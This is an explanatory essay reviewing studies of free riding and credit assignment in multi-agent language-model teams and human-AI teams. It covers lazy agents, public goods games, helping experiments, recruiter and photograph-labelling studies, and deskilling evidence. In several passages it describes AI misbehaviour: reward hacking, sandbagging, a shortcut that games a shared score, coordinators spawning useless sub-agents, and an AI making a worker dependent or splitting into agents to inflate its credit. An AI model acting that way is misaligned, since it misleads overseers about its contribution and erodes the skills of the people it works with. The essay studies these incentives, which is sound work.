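Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in a team of language models that take turns on mathematics problems. A planner breaks the problem into steps and monitors progress, and a reasoner does the calculations. An existing training method, ReMA, gives every turn the same credit based on whether the final answer is correct, so the two agents have a common reward.

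Under this training, the reasoner came to do very little, often returning a blank or repeating what the planner had written. In one problem, the team had to find how many ways the letters of "ELLIPSE" can be arranged. The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 2,520. The reasoner first returned a blank, then gave the same answer. A team trained with Zhang and colleagues' own method found the correct answer, 1,260, after its reasoner counted the letters.

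To measure laziness, the researchers tested how much one agent's step influenced the next. They blocked the model's attention to that step, attention being the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier text. They then compared the model's predictions for the next step with and without the block. If the predictions hardly changed, the blocked step had little influence. Influence differs from usefulness, because a wrong calculation that misleads the planner has a lot of influence, while a correct one that confirms what the planner expected may have almost none.

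The researchers compared four versions of the team on MATH500, a test with 500 problems:

| Team | Reasoner's influence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Substantial | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | Much lower than the planner's | 74.4% |
| Trained with ReMA, plus a prompt against trivial replies | Higher, but below the untrained team's | 75.6% |
| Trained with Zhang and colleagues' method | Rose during training | 78.4% |

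The fall from 75.0% to 74.4% is only three problems and could easily be chance. The harm from laziness is clearer across seven mathematics tests. A model trained alone averaged 55.1% on these, the ReMA team 52.0%, and the team trained with the new method 58.4%. ReMA training was also unstable. The reasoner's influence eventually approached zero, and the team's reward collapsed after about 150 training steps.

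The planner and the reasoner were one model with two sets of instructions, and every training update changed both. The model had learned to do the work in one role and not in the other. It wasn't saving itself work by leaving it to someone else, as one of the men loading the truck might. Two separately trained models might behave differently.

### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the laziness to the training formula. ReMA uses a version of GRPO that averages over the turns in each attempt, so that long attempts don't dominate training. The effect of turn t on the model is

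g_t = Z_t / T

where Z_t is the update that the turn would otherwise cause and T is the number of turns in the attempt. Suppose two attempts begin in the same way and both reach the right answer, one in 2 turns and the other in 6. If Z_t is the same size in both, the turn has three times as much effect in the short attempt, because 1/2 is three times 1/6. Their theorem states the general condition: the short attempt has the stronger effect unless Z_t in the long attempt is larger by at least the ratio of their lengths, which is 3 here. Blank and copied replies tend to go with short attempts. In the first 20 steps of training, attempts with lazy behaviour had consistently fewer turns than the others.

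When both attempts fail, the formula penalises the shorter one three times as strongly per turn, although Zhang and colleagues write that it favours the shorter attempt in this case too. Suppose that, of four attempts at a problem, two are short and two are long, and one of each succeeds. GRPO gives the successes +1 and the failures −1. Per turn, the short attempts get +1/2 and −1/2 and the long ones get +1/6 and −1/6, so each pair cancels out. The division therefore doesn't create a preference for short attempts when they succeed no more often than long ones. If they succeed more often, perhaps because the planner can already solve many problems alone, the division amplifies their advantage.

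Zhang and colleagues removed the division, but found that this only partly cured the laziness. They added a reward for influence, averaged over steps that express much the same idea, and trained the reasoner to discard its earlier work and start again when it had gone wrong. They then took out one change at a time:

| Version | AMC23 | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 62.5% | 52.3% |
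| With the division put back | 55.0% | 47.9% |
| Without the influence reward | 52.5% | 45.3% |
| Without restarts | 57.5% | 50.6% |

AMC23 has 40 competition problems, so each difference in results on it amounts to only two to four problems, but the order is the same on the olympiad problems. The laziness therefore came partly from a formula that a designer can change while keeping the common reward. The influence reward mattered at least as much, which fits the idea that a single score for the whole attempt gave the reasoner too little information about its own part.

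More detailed credit can also make things worse. When Zhang and colleagues had a separate model score every turn, training collapsed after about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task any better.

In a 2026 survey of multi-agent training, Chenchen Zhang lists free riding among the main risks of a shared team reward, and SHARP among the methods that address it, but gives no figures for how common free riding is. Zhang also lists lazy agents as a risk of rewarding agents individually, since their credit may come mostly from easy subtasks. Individual rewards therefore may not prevent laziness either.

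Zhang also warns that academic results may overestimate how well credit methods work at the scale companies use. Most of the academic methods in the survey trained on attempts of about 100 steps or fewer, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI reports up to 1,500 steps for its Kimi agents.

### When helping has a stated price

Economists often study free riding with public goods games, in which players choose how much of their own money to put into a shared pot. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a language model play 15 rounds. In each round, a player received 20 tokens and contributed c of them. The pot grew by 60%, and the N members of the group shared it equally:

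payoff = 20 − c + 1.6 × (total contributions) / N

When all seven players are in one group, each contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but returns only 0.23 to the player who gave it. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. In each round, the players also chose between a group whose members could spend extra tokens to reward or punish one another and a group without this option.

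| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riders (gave 5 or less) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the earlier experiment that inspired this one gave 18.3. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason cooperate less, but o3-mini gave more on average when it reasoned more, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The models' choice of group may explain some of the gap. Llama-3.3-70B almost always chose the group with rewards and punishments, while o1-mini chose it only 28% of the time. All these models are from 2024 or early 2025, so their contribution rates are a poor guide to how much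 current models would contribute.

Players in the game keep whatever they don't contribute, so it doesn't test a common reward. Under a common reward, each contributed token would raise every player's reward by 0.6, so nobody would gain by keeping tokens.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested newer models on a more controlled version of the same conflict. Each agent has to choose between several options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only another agent can find out which. An agent that helps pays a fee and gives up 0.35 that it could have earned on a task of its own. In the most controlled experiment, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that helping always led to a team success worth 1 in total, which the two agents divided. The helper's gain was therefore

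share of the team's success − 0.35 − fee

With a fee of 0.10, helping always leaves the team 0.55 better off, but the helper gains only if its share is above 45%. Malenfant varied the share and the fee, and three models switched close to the point where helping began to pay. The table shows how often they helped:

| Model | Helper loses 0.05 | Helper breaks even | Helper gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
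| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Other models helped more often. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where it lost more by helping than it gained. Even Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3% of them, oddly more often than when the loss was only 0.05. Both models could always identify the choice with the higher payoff, so arithmetic mistakes don't explain these decisions. Their visible reasoning sometimes mentioned the loss but gave priority to keeping the partner away from the unsafe option.

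Some models respond to a fee on effort almost exactly as Holmström's workers would, and others largely ignore it. The fee was only a number in the prompt, though, not a charge for real computing power. The reward was also divided among the agents. If each had received the full reward of 1, helping would have been worthwhile at any fee below 0.65.

Models that helped a scripted partner didn't always help in free play. When copies of Fable 5 played each other, they helped 56% of the time when there was no fee, but only 6% when the fee was 0.15. At that fee, two agents that successfully helped each other would have earned 0.50 each, versus 0.35 each for working on their own tasks. Some of the failure to help may have been due to incompetence, since fewer than half of Fable 5's replies followed the required format in the game's standard setting.

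### Success without help

Malenfant also used a procedure that repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompt to raise the whole team's average score, which is close to training on a common reward. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the rate of helping fell from 51% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the unsafe option always looked most valuable. The rewritten prompts told the agents to avoid that option and take the next best, so they no longer needed to ask for help. The agents weren't free-riding on their teammates' work, because hardly any of them were helping.

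The shortcut's success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant made the unsafe option unpredictable from its apparent value, and to 0% when the least valuable-looking option became the unsafe one. Three rewritten prompts for Opus 4.8 all reached 100% success in the original game, so the shared score couldn't be used to tell that one had the agents help every time while the other two had them almost never help.

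Malenfant's remedy was a form of difference reward that credited help by comparing the result with the best replay in which the agent didn't help. The comparison covered several versions of each problem that looked identical but had different unsafe options, so no shortcut worked in all of them. Muse Spark then helped every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game. But when the option that looked least valuable was the unsafe one, only 7% of its help produced a better result than the best replay without it. A desk that counted contributions would have rated these agents highly for help that was mostly unnecessary.

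### Holding back on purpose

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen mention that AI agents have sometimes hidden their abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, but give no data on how often this happens in teams. The agents in the public goods games and in Malenfant's experiments chose to hold back, but they did so openly, and the rules allowed it. The reasoner's blank replies on the mathematics problems were just as visible and could have resulted from the training process without any intention to deceive.

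An experiment would have to show three things to demonstrate deliberate withholding under a common reward: that a model can do the work, that it does less when a teammate's work secures the reward, and that it presents the result as its best. Zhang and colleagues, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, and Malenfant didn't test for that combination.

A support desk whose AI system has started writing empty handover summaries could look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. If retraining without the length penalty brings useful summaries back, the penalty was too high. If useful summaries return only after retraining with clearer credit for each one, the system probably hadn't learned that they mattered. But if the same model writes good summaries as soon as it is told that no experienced worker is available, it already had the ability, and the desk should investigate whether it was withholding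 effort.

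## Do people work less when an AI system shares the task?

People find effort burdensome whether or not a bonus scheme accounts for it, so they have a clearer reason than AI systems to leave work to a teammate. Most experiments on the question compare people who work with an AI system to people who work without one, and pay both groups by the same rule, as the Procter & Gamble researchers did. These experiments can show that people do less when they work with an AI system, but not whether a different credit rule would have prevented this.

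### Getting in each other's way

In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) randomly placed AI players in teams playing a Nintendo Switch game. Participants first played four one-minute rounds alone, which measured their skill (*When AI Teammates Come on Board*, 2024). Teams then had one minute to collect the ingredients for a recipe. According to Columbia Business School, the game's built-in AI player can outperform the vast majority of people, yet teams did worse when it replaced a person.

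Lost coordination or lost effort could lower the score. Suppose two players can each collect ten ingredients, but they run for the same one three times. They finish with 17 instead of 20 because they coordinated poorly, although both tried as hard as they could. Effort is lost when one player relaxes because the partner is so good, and this counts as free riding if the partner's work secures the bonus.

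The researchers found signs of both worse coordination and lower effort. People anticipated the automated player's movements less well and bumped into teammates more often. The working-paper version of *Super Mario Meets AI* also reports lower trust and less individual effort. The researchers randomly introduced both automated players and new hires, but a change of teammate can disrupt coordination and effort at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from each. A fall in one person's score doesn't prove that they tried less, because a player who keeps colliding with a partner collects less however hard they try.

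The differences between teams point more towards poor coordination than towards slacking. The damage was greatest in the short term and in teams of low or medium skill, while highly skilled teams didn't suffer. Columbia Business School suggests that skilled teams had routines that helped them adjust to the AI player. Routines help people predict each other, but they don't make slacking less attractive. Money doesn't seem to have been the main problem either, since people disliked working with the AI player even when it earned them a higher bonus.

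Merely believing that a teammate is an AI system may hurt a team's performance. Qin (2025) describes an experiment with teams of three in which the supposed AI teammate was really an expert human player. These teams performed significantly worse than teams that knew they were all human. Their members also blinked more and their pupils dilated more, which Qin interprets as heightened arousal. This looks more like strain than reduced effort. But an expert pretending to be a machine may behave differently from an ordinary teammate, so the belief may not explain the whole gap.

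### When other people may ask an AI system for advice

In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) report an April 2026 experiment that tested a more indirect effect on 241 people in Germany. None of them had an AI teammate. The two main groups, of about 80 people each, couldn't use AI. One group knew that nobody else could either, while the other knew that some of the people they played with might consult it. Everyone received €4 plus earnings from one of two games, and the payoffs were the same in both groups.

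The first was a public goods game for four players, with 20 tokens each. A token that a player kept was worth one coin, or €0.10. A token in the shared pot gave every member 0.4 coins, so the group gained 1.6 coins but the giver lost 0.6. In the second, a weakest-link game, players divided 20 hours between a private project and a joint one:

payoff = 20 − own hours + 1.6 × (fewest hours anyone gave)

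If all four players give 20 hours, each earns 32 coins. If one gives only 10, that player earns 26 and the other three earn 16, because their extra hours are wasted. Players gain nothing from free riding, since each does best by matching the lowest contribution they expect from the others.

| Average | Nobody could use AI | Others might use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| Tokens expected from others | 7.79 | 7.28 |
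| Tokens they thought others considered appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 |
| Hours contributed | 12.62 | 10.40 |
| Hours expected from others | 11.38 | 9.41 |

Contributions fell by 22% in the first game and 18% in the second. (Atella-Suri and Kube report 29% and 21% because they divide each gap by the lower figure.) Both differences are statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.042 and p = 0.031). Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted the first fall but expected contributions to rise in the second game, because they thought AI advice would help people see that everyone gains from high effort.

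The reasons seem to differ between the games. In the weakest-link game, people expected the others to give about two hours less, and sensibly gave about two hours less themselves. In the public goods game, people's expectations of what others would give hardly changed, but they thought others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate. The share of people who never contributed was nearly the same, at 12% and 13%, so the possibility of AI advice didn't create a new group of free riders. Participants felt less close to group members who might use AI.

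Whether their pessimism was justified depends on the model. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots for advice on each game 100 times. In the public goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 runs, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything in 54. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended giving no hours in 81 runs, while Gemini recommended giving all 20 hours in 95 runs.

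The "hours" were tokens, and participants did no actual work. The experiment is therefore evidence about people's willingness to give up money for a group, and only indirectly about how hard they would work in an office where colleagues use AI.

### Two thousand people writing advertisements

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) recorded real work in a much larger experiment. They paired 1,258 people with an AI agent and 976 with one another. Participants had 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It could chat, write text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an advertisement. Participants weren't told during the task whether their partner was human.

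Every participant received $9, plus a chance of a $100 prize that depended on the quantity and quality of their advertisements and how well the ads performed online. Ju and Aral awarded two of these prizes, an average of about 9 cents per participant. Both kinds of team had the same pay scheme, so this experiment, too, varied only the partner.

People working with the agent submitted 50% more advertisements per person than people working in pairs, with each pair's output divided by two. Based on the totals, each person with an agent submitted about 5.8 advertisements and each pair of people submitted about 7.6, so a second person added more to a team's output than the agent did. An employer who pays by the hour may still prefer the agent. Nobody in Ju and Aral's experiment worked alone, so it can't show how much the agent added to one person's work, or whether that person tried less hard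 than they would have alone.

In the logs, people working with an agent made 62% fewer direct changes to the text than people working with another person, but they sent 62% more messages, and more of those messages concerned the task. The agent did 58% of the text work. In a pair of people, each partner does 50% on average by definition, so people handed over only 8 percentage points more to the agent than to a human partner. This estimate is rough because Ju and Aral attributed text to the agent when more than ten characters appeared at once, which could also happen when a person pasted something in.

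Participants who recognised that their partner was an AI agent delegated more, but they also sent more messages and made slightly more edits than those who didn't, which seems more like supervising than slacking. The heaviest delegators submitted fewer advertisements, which may suggest some disengagement. But the relationship is weak, with about 0.14 fewer advertisements for every additional 10 percentage points of text delegated. It is also only a correlation, since people chose how much to delegate.

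More delegation was associated with better text, but not with better images. Overall, human raters rated the text from human-AI teams 0.33 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the images 0.13 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where they appeared nearly 5 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. Neither kind of team had a significant advantage in cost per click, click-through rate or the time people spent reading the report, so the people who typed less didn't produce noticeably less effective advertisements.

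### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI system

Delegating is riskier when the person's job is to catch the AI system's mistakes. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an older experiment that used prediction algorithms rather than chatbots. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

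Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI system but kept the credit rule the same. One group of participants had no AI help. The others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew which kind they had. Participants judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then the remaining 32 without it. They all received their usual hourly rate, which averaged $40.25, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

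Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application than those with the 85% system and were less likely to follow its advice. They were more accurate on a ten-point scale that took their confidence into account. They also got a larger share of decisions right, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Most of the advantage came from more experienced recruiters.

Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with either high-quality or low-quality AI did better on average than those with none, though the better system lost some of its advantage because people paid less attention when using it. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book that overstates this result, saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all".

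### Why a firm may want a less reliable system

In 2020, Athey, Bryan and Gans modelled how organisations should design AI systems and divide decisions between them and people, given that people may stop paying attention (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2020). An employer that needs a person's effort may do better to leave the final decision with that person and to invest less in making the AI system reliable.

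*Delegation and Verification under AI* showed with refunds that a worker may stop checking once the AI system improves. The employer then has to decide how to pay the worker to check again. Suppose each right decision earns the worker a $10 bonus, and studying a case gives a 95% chance of deciding it correctly. The worker will study only if it adds at least $1.50 to the expected bonus. With a system that is right 75% of the time, studying adds $2, so the worker studies and 95% of decisions are right. With a system that is right 85% of the time, studying adds only $1, so the worker accepts the system's answers and 85% are right.

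The employer could instead keep the better system and raise the bonus to $16. Studying would then be worth $1.60, but the bonus would cost $15.20 per case. With the worse system, the same accuracy costs $9.50 per case, so using a worse system can be a cheaper way to get people to study.

A difference reward could avoid this problem. The employer could pay a fixed wage plus $16 whenever the worker corrects a mistake by the AI system, and deduct $16 whenever the worker replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Studying would again be worth $1.60 to the worker, but the payments would average only $1.60 per case, because the worker would no longer earn a bonus for the 85% of cases that the system gets right anyway. The employer would need a record of the system's answer and a reliable way to find out later which answer was correct.

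None of this applies when the AI system is more accurate than a person who studies the case. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did best when the recommendations were perfect, and they would have done even better if they had followed all of them.

### Paying for thought where it helps

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, did vary the credit rule. They begin with a formula for when a person will accept an AI system's answer without working on the problem. Let P_AI and P_H be the probabilities that the AI system and the person are right, γ the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the cost of effort. The person accepts the answer if

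P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a correct answer pays 6p, a wrong answer carries no penalty, and the person dislikes the effort of thinking as much as losing 1p. A person who would be right 80% of the time is then better off accepting the answer of any system that is right more than about 63% of the time, even if their own answer would be more likely to be correct. An extra payment of 1.25p for each correct answer the person works out would remove this bias. This is λ/P_H, where λ is the 1p of effort and P_H is the person's 80% accuracy.

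To test such payments, Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs with an AI system's help. Each person received £1 plus up to £1.80 under one of three rules:

- No bonus: 6p for every correct answer, whoever produced it.
- Fixed bonus: 3p for every correct answer, plus 3p if the person had chosen to solve it.
- Targeted bonus: 3p for every correct answer, plus 6p if the person had chosen to solve it and the AI system's confidence was low.

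The photographs included ten that people usually identified better than the AI system, ten that the system identified better, and ten with little difference.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI system's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct, where people were better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
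| Correct, where the AI system was better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Correct, where they were similar | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people less willing to accept the AI system's answer. The fixed bonus did not raise overall accuracy, while the targeted bonus raised it by one percentage point, and by about 7.5 points where people had the most to add.

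Holstein and colleagues report these gains in accuracy as highly significant, which is hard to reconcile with how small they were. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people, a difference has to be at least about 0.36 standard deviations to be significant. Accuracy rose by 0.09 standard deviations overall and by 0.25 where people were better, while acceptance fell by more than 1.3 standard deviations. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the credit rule changed what people did, but much weaker evidence that it improved their answers.

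People also worked more slowly under the targeted bonus and reported a higher mental load. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person with that bonus, 16.3 without a bonus and 17.0 with the fixed one. A hospital might accept fewer cases for greater accuracy, but a support desk with a long queue might not.

Some people chose to solve a photograph and then entered the AI system's answer to collect the bonus. Cases where a person chose to solve a photograph and gave the same answer as the system were most common under the fixed bonus, at 45.4%, compared with 31.8% under the targeted bonus and 17.3% without a bonus. Some of these matches were surely honest, since people who solve more photographs will agree with the system more often. But several participants said they chose to solve photographs for the money when they already agreed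 with the system.

The targeted bonus is close to a difference reward because it pays for effort where a person is likely to improve on the AI system. But it still pays someone who submits the system's own answer, while a true difference reward would pay nothing because the result would have been the same without the person.

### When one worker's shirking spreads

The recruiters and the photograph sorters each worked alone with an AI system. In a longer chain of workers, an AI system can also affect how people respond to one another. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the employer sees only whether a project succeeded, but each worker can see whether the previous one did any work. The workers' efforts are complementary, so one worker's effort is worth less when another has shirked.

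Suppose three workers gather the details of a case, diagnose the problem and write the solution. The project always succeeds if all three work, and each one who shirks halves the chance of success. For each worker, the effort of working is as bad as losing $84, and the employer pays them only if the project succeeds.

The last worker needs $168 to be willing to work. Working then leaves $168 − $84 = $84, the same on average as shirking and being paid half the time. But if the middle worker has already shirked, the last worker's effort raises the chance of success only from 25% to 50%. That increase is worth $42, less than the $84 that effort costs, so the last worker shirks too.

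This threat lowers the payments needed to motivate the other two workers. If the middle worker shirks, the last one follows, and the chance of success falls to 25% instead of 50%, so the middle worker needs only $112. If the first worker shirks, both others follow and the chance falls to 12.5%, so $96 is enough. The three payments total $376. If the workers couldn't see one another, each would need $168, for a total of $504. Nobody shirks in equilibrium, because everyone knows that shirking would spread.

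An AI system that always works breaks the chain. Suppose it takes the middle position. If the first worker shirks, the AI system does its part anyway, and the last worker sees completed work and carries on. The first worker's shirking now reduces the chance of success only to 50%, so the first worker needs $168. The table shows what the employer pays in each case, including $84 to run the AI system:

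| Where the employer uses the AI system | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | $376 |
| Always in the middle | $420 |
| Always first, or always last | $364 |
| First 45% of the time, last 55% | $358 |

In a team of three, replacing the middle worker with an AI system costs more than using no AI system, because it separates the two remaining people. Replacing a worker at either end leaves the other two next to each other, so one can still respond to the other's shirking. Cheng and colleagues prove that the best strategy for teams of three never replaces the middle worker.

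They also prove that the employer should vary the AI system's position without telling the workers where it is. In the example, the middle worker needs $112 if the AI system is first and $168 if it is last. A worker who knew the position each time would need about $143 on average, but one who knows only the odds needs $137. The employer may also do best to leave the AI system idle part of the time if the first contribution to a project matters disproportionately, because a guaranteed contribution from the AI system would make everybody else's shirking less harmful.

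People don't work less in this model if the employer adjusts their pay. When the AI system alternates between the two ends, the first worker's payment rises from $96 to $112 and the middle worker's from $112 to $137. The last worker still gets $168 for a successful project, but works on fewer than half of the projects. If the employer instead put the AI system in the middle and left the first worker's pay at $96, that worker would get $48 from shirking and $12 from working, after subtracting the cost of effort.

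Cheng and colleagues find that the employer would prefer an AI system that can also shirk. In the example, a system that stopped whenever the previous step was missing would pass the consequences of shirking down the chain, as a person would. A support desk could similarly have its AI system return a case that arrives without proper notes, instead of guessing what the worker left out. But in the model, missing work always means shirking. At a real support desk, the worker might have been ill or overloaded, and the customer would have to wait whatever the reason.

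## Can a member gain credit by inflating its part or weakening a teammate?

Besides shirking, a member can put effort into gaining credit instead of improving the team's result. Under a last-touch rule, it can fake the last touch, as in click injection, or count a customer's silence as success, as in Fin's assumed resolutions. Difference rewards and Shapley values are harder to game this way because they base credit on changes in the result. But they also depend on what a member's teammates would achieve without it and on who counts as a separate member, and a member may be able to influence both.

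### Making a teammate dependent

Suppose the desk's AI system stops explaining its answers and handles every routine case itself. The worker gets out of practice and would now solve only 10 cases a week alone, down from 40. The two together solve 90, down from 100, and the AI system alone would still solve 30. Its credit changes as follows:

| Credit rule | AI system's credit before | After |
|---|---|---|
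| Common reward | 100 | 90 |
| Equal share | 50 | 45 |
| Difference reward, worker measured again | 60 | 80 |
| Difference reward, baseline fixed at 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Shapley value, worker measured again | 45 | 55 |
| Shapley value, solo results fixed at 40 and 30 | 45 | 40 |

The team solves 10 fewer cases, but the AI system gets more credit under both rules that use a new measurement of the worker's solo result. Its difference reward rises whenever the worker's solo result falls by more than the team's. Here the solo result falls by 30 and the team's by 10, so the reward rises by 20. The AI system's Shapley value rises by 10, and the worker's falls from 55 to 35.

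The proof that difference rewards are aligned doesn't apply here, because it assumes the member can't affect the baseline. Fixing the baseline at 40 in advance makes that assumption true. The AI system then loses 10 cases' worth of credit when the team solves 10 fewer cases.

A fixed baseline becomes outdated, though. If the company simplifies its products, the worker might solve 55 cases alone and the team 110. With the baseline still at 40, the vendor would get credit for 110 − 40 = 70 cases while adding only 55. If the products become more complicated, the worker might solve 20 cases alone and the team 65. The vendor would then get credit for 25 cases while adding 45, and might leave. In both situations the vendor still gets credit for every extra case the team solves, so an outdated baseline gives it the wrong total credit but preserves its incentive to improve the system.

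Updating the baseline at each renewal brings back the original problem. Suppose the desk keeps the same baseline for a year and then measures the worker again. A vendor whose system makes the worker dependent early in the first year loses credit for 10 cases a week until the renewal, then gains credit for 20 a week, so it has a net gain before the end of the second year.

A model trained on individual chats is unlikely to learn this strategy, because the worker's decline takes months and no single attempt's score reflects it. The vendor is in a better position to benefit. It could compare two versions of the system by testing workers with and without each one after six months of use. The version that leaves workers less able to cope alone may then look more helpful, even if nobody at the vendor intended to weaken them.

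### Does unaided performance fall?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark suspected growths. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

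This study compared two periods, and something else may have changed between them. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but the change was not statistically significant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in this study, and lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients among the other possible explanations.

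A later trial in Norway found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI software. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
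| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95% range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian results are consistent with a modest decline but not with one that large. The two trials used different software and counted different growths. The Norwegian software also hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may have had little reason to rely on it.

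AI systems may also improve unaided performance. In a comparison of only six doctors, those who had trained with computer-aided detection software later did better independent work than those who had trained without it (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*).

If the Polish drop is real and a support worker's skill declined in the same proportion, the worker's solo result would fall from 40 cases to about 32. If the team still solved 100, the AI system's difference reward would rise from 60 to about 68 without anybody trying to raise it. The makers of the colonoscopy software were not rewarded this way in these studies. The evidence suggests that a baseline can fall, but it doesn't show that an AI system or its vendor would lower it on purpose.

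The Polish study also reveals a weakness in measuring uplift by randomly giving the worker some cases to handle alone. If the worker loses skill, their results on those cases get worse, which makes the AI system look better. A desk could instead compare workers who use the system with similar workers who never do. That baseline would reflect changes in the products and customers but not the system's effect on its users. However, each worker in the comparison group would solve only 40 cases a week instead of contributing to 100.

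Comparing separate groups would also reward a system that teaches. Suppose the AI system's explanations raise the worker's solo result from 40 to 60 and the team's result to 105. The system's difference reward would fall from 60 to 45 if the desk measured the same worker alone again, but would rise to 65 if the desk used a comparison group that still solves 40.

### Splitting and duplicating an AI system

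A vendor can also change its credit, without affecting anyone's work, by changing how many members it appears to supply. Suppose the person and the AI system solve 100 cases together and neither solves any alone. Each has a Shapley value of 50. The vendor then divides its system into one agent that looks up the customer's record and another that drafts the reply. If the desk needs both agents, it has three equally necessary members, each with a Shapley value of 33.3, and the vendor's credit rises to 66.7 for the same work. With k necessary agents, the vendor would get credit for k/(k + 1) of the result, or 80 cases if it supplies four.

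Running two copies of the whole system has the opposite effect. The person is still indispensable, but each copy can replace the other. The person adds all 100 cases unless they join before both copies, which happens in a third of the possible orders. The person therefore gets 66.7 and the two copies share 33.3. Other rules respond differently:

| Vendor's total credit | One AI system | Two necessary agents | Two copies |
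|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Equal share for each member | 50 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Difference reward | 100 | 200 | 0 |

Duplicating a system does increase its vendor's credit under the Shapley value if the system already has a rival that could replace it. Suppose two vendors' systems could each solve all 100 cases alone. Each vendor would get credit for 50 cases, but a vendor that entered two copies would get credit for 66.7.

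In the running example, the gain from splitting is smaller. The two agents still get full credit for the 30 cases that the AI system solves alone. For the 30 cases that need everyone, they now get two-thirds of the credit instead of half. The vendor's total rises from 45 to 50, and the person's falls from 55 to 50.

The desk can avoid this by treating everything one vendor supplies as a single member. The vendor still benefits if dividing the work between specialised agents helps solve more cases. However, the desk has to know who owns each agent, which could be difficult in a marketplace where one company trades under several names. These calculations show only that an incentive exists, not that any vendor has split a system to exploit it.

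Training can create a similar problem when the reward favours using more agents. Zhang calls it pseudo-parallelism: an AI system that coordinates others starts sub-agents that do nothing useful, because its reward includes a bonus for parallel work. Moonshot AI's published reward for the coordinator in its Kimi system has three parts:

r = r_perf + λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish

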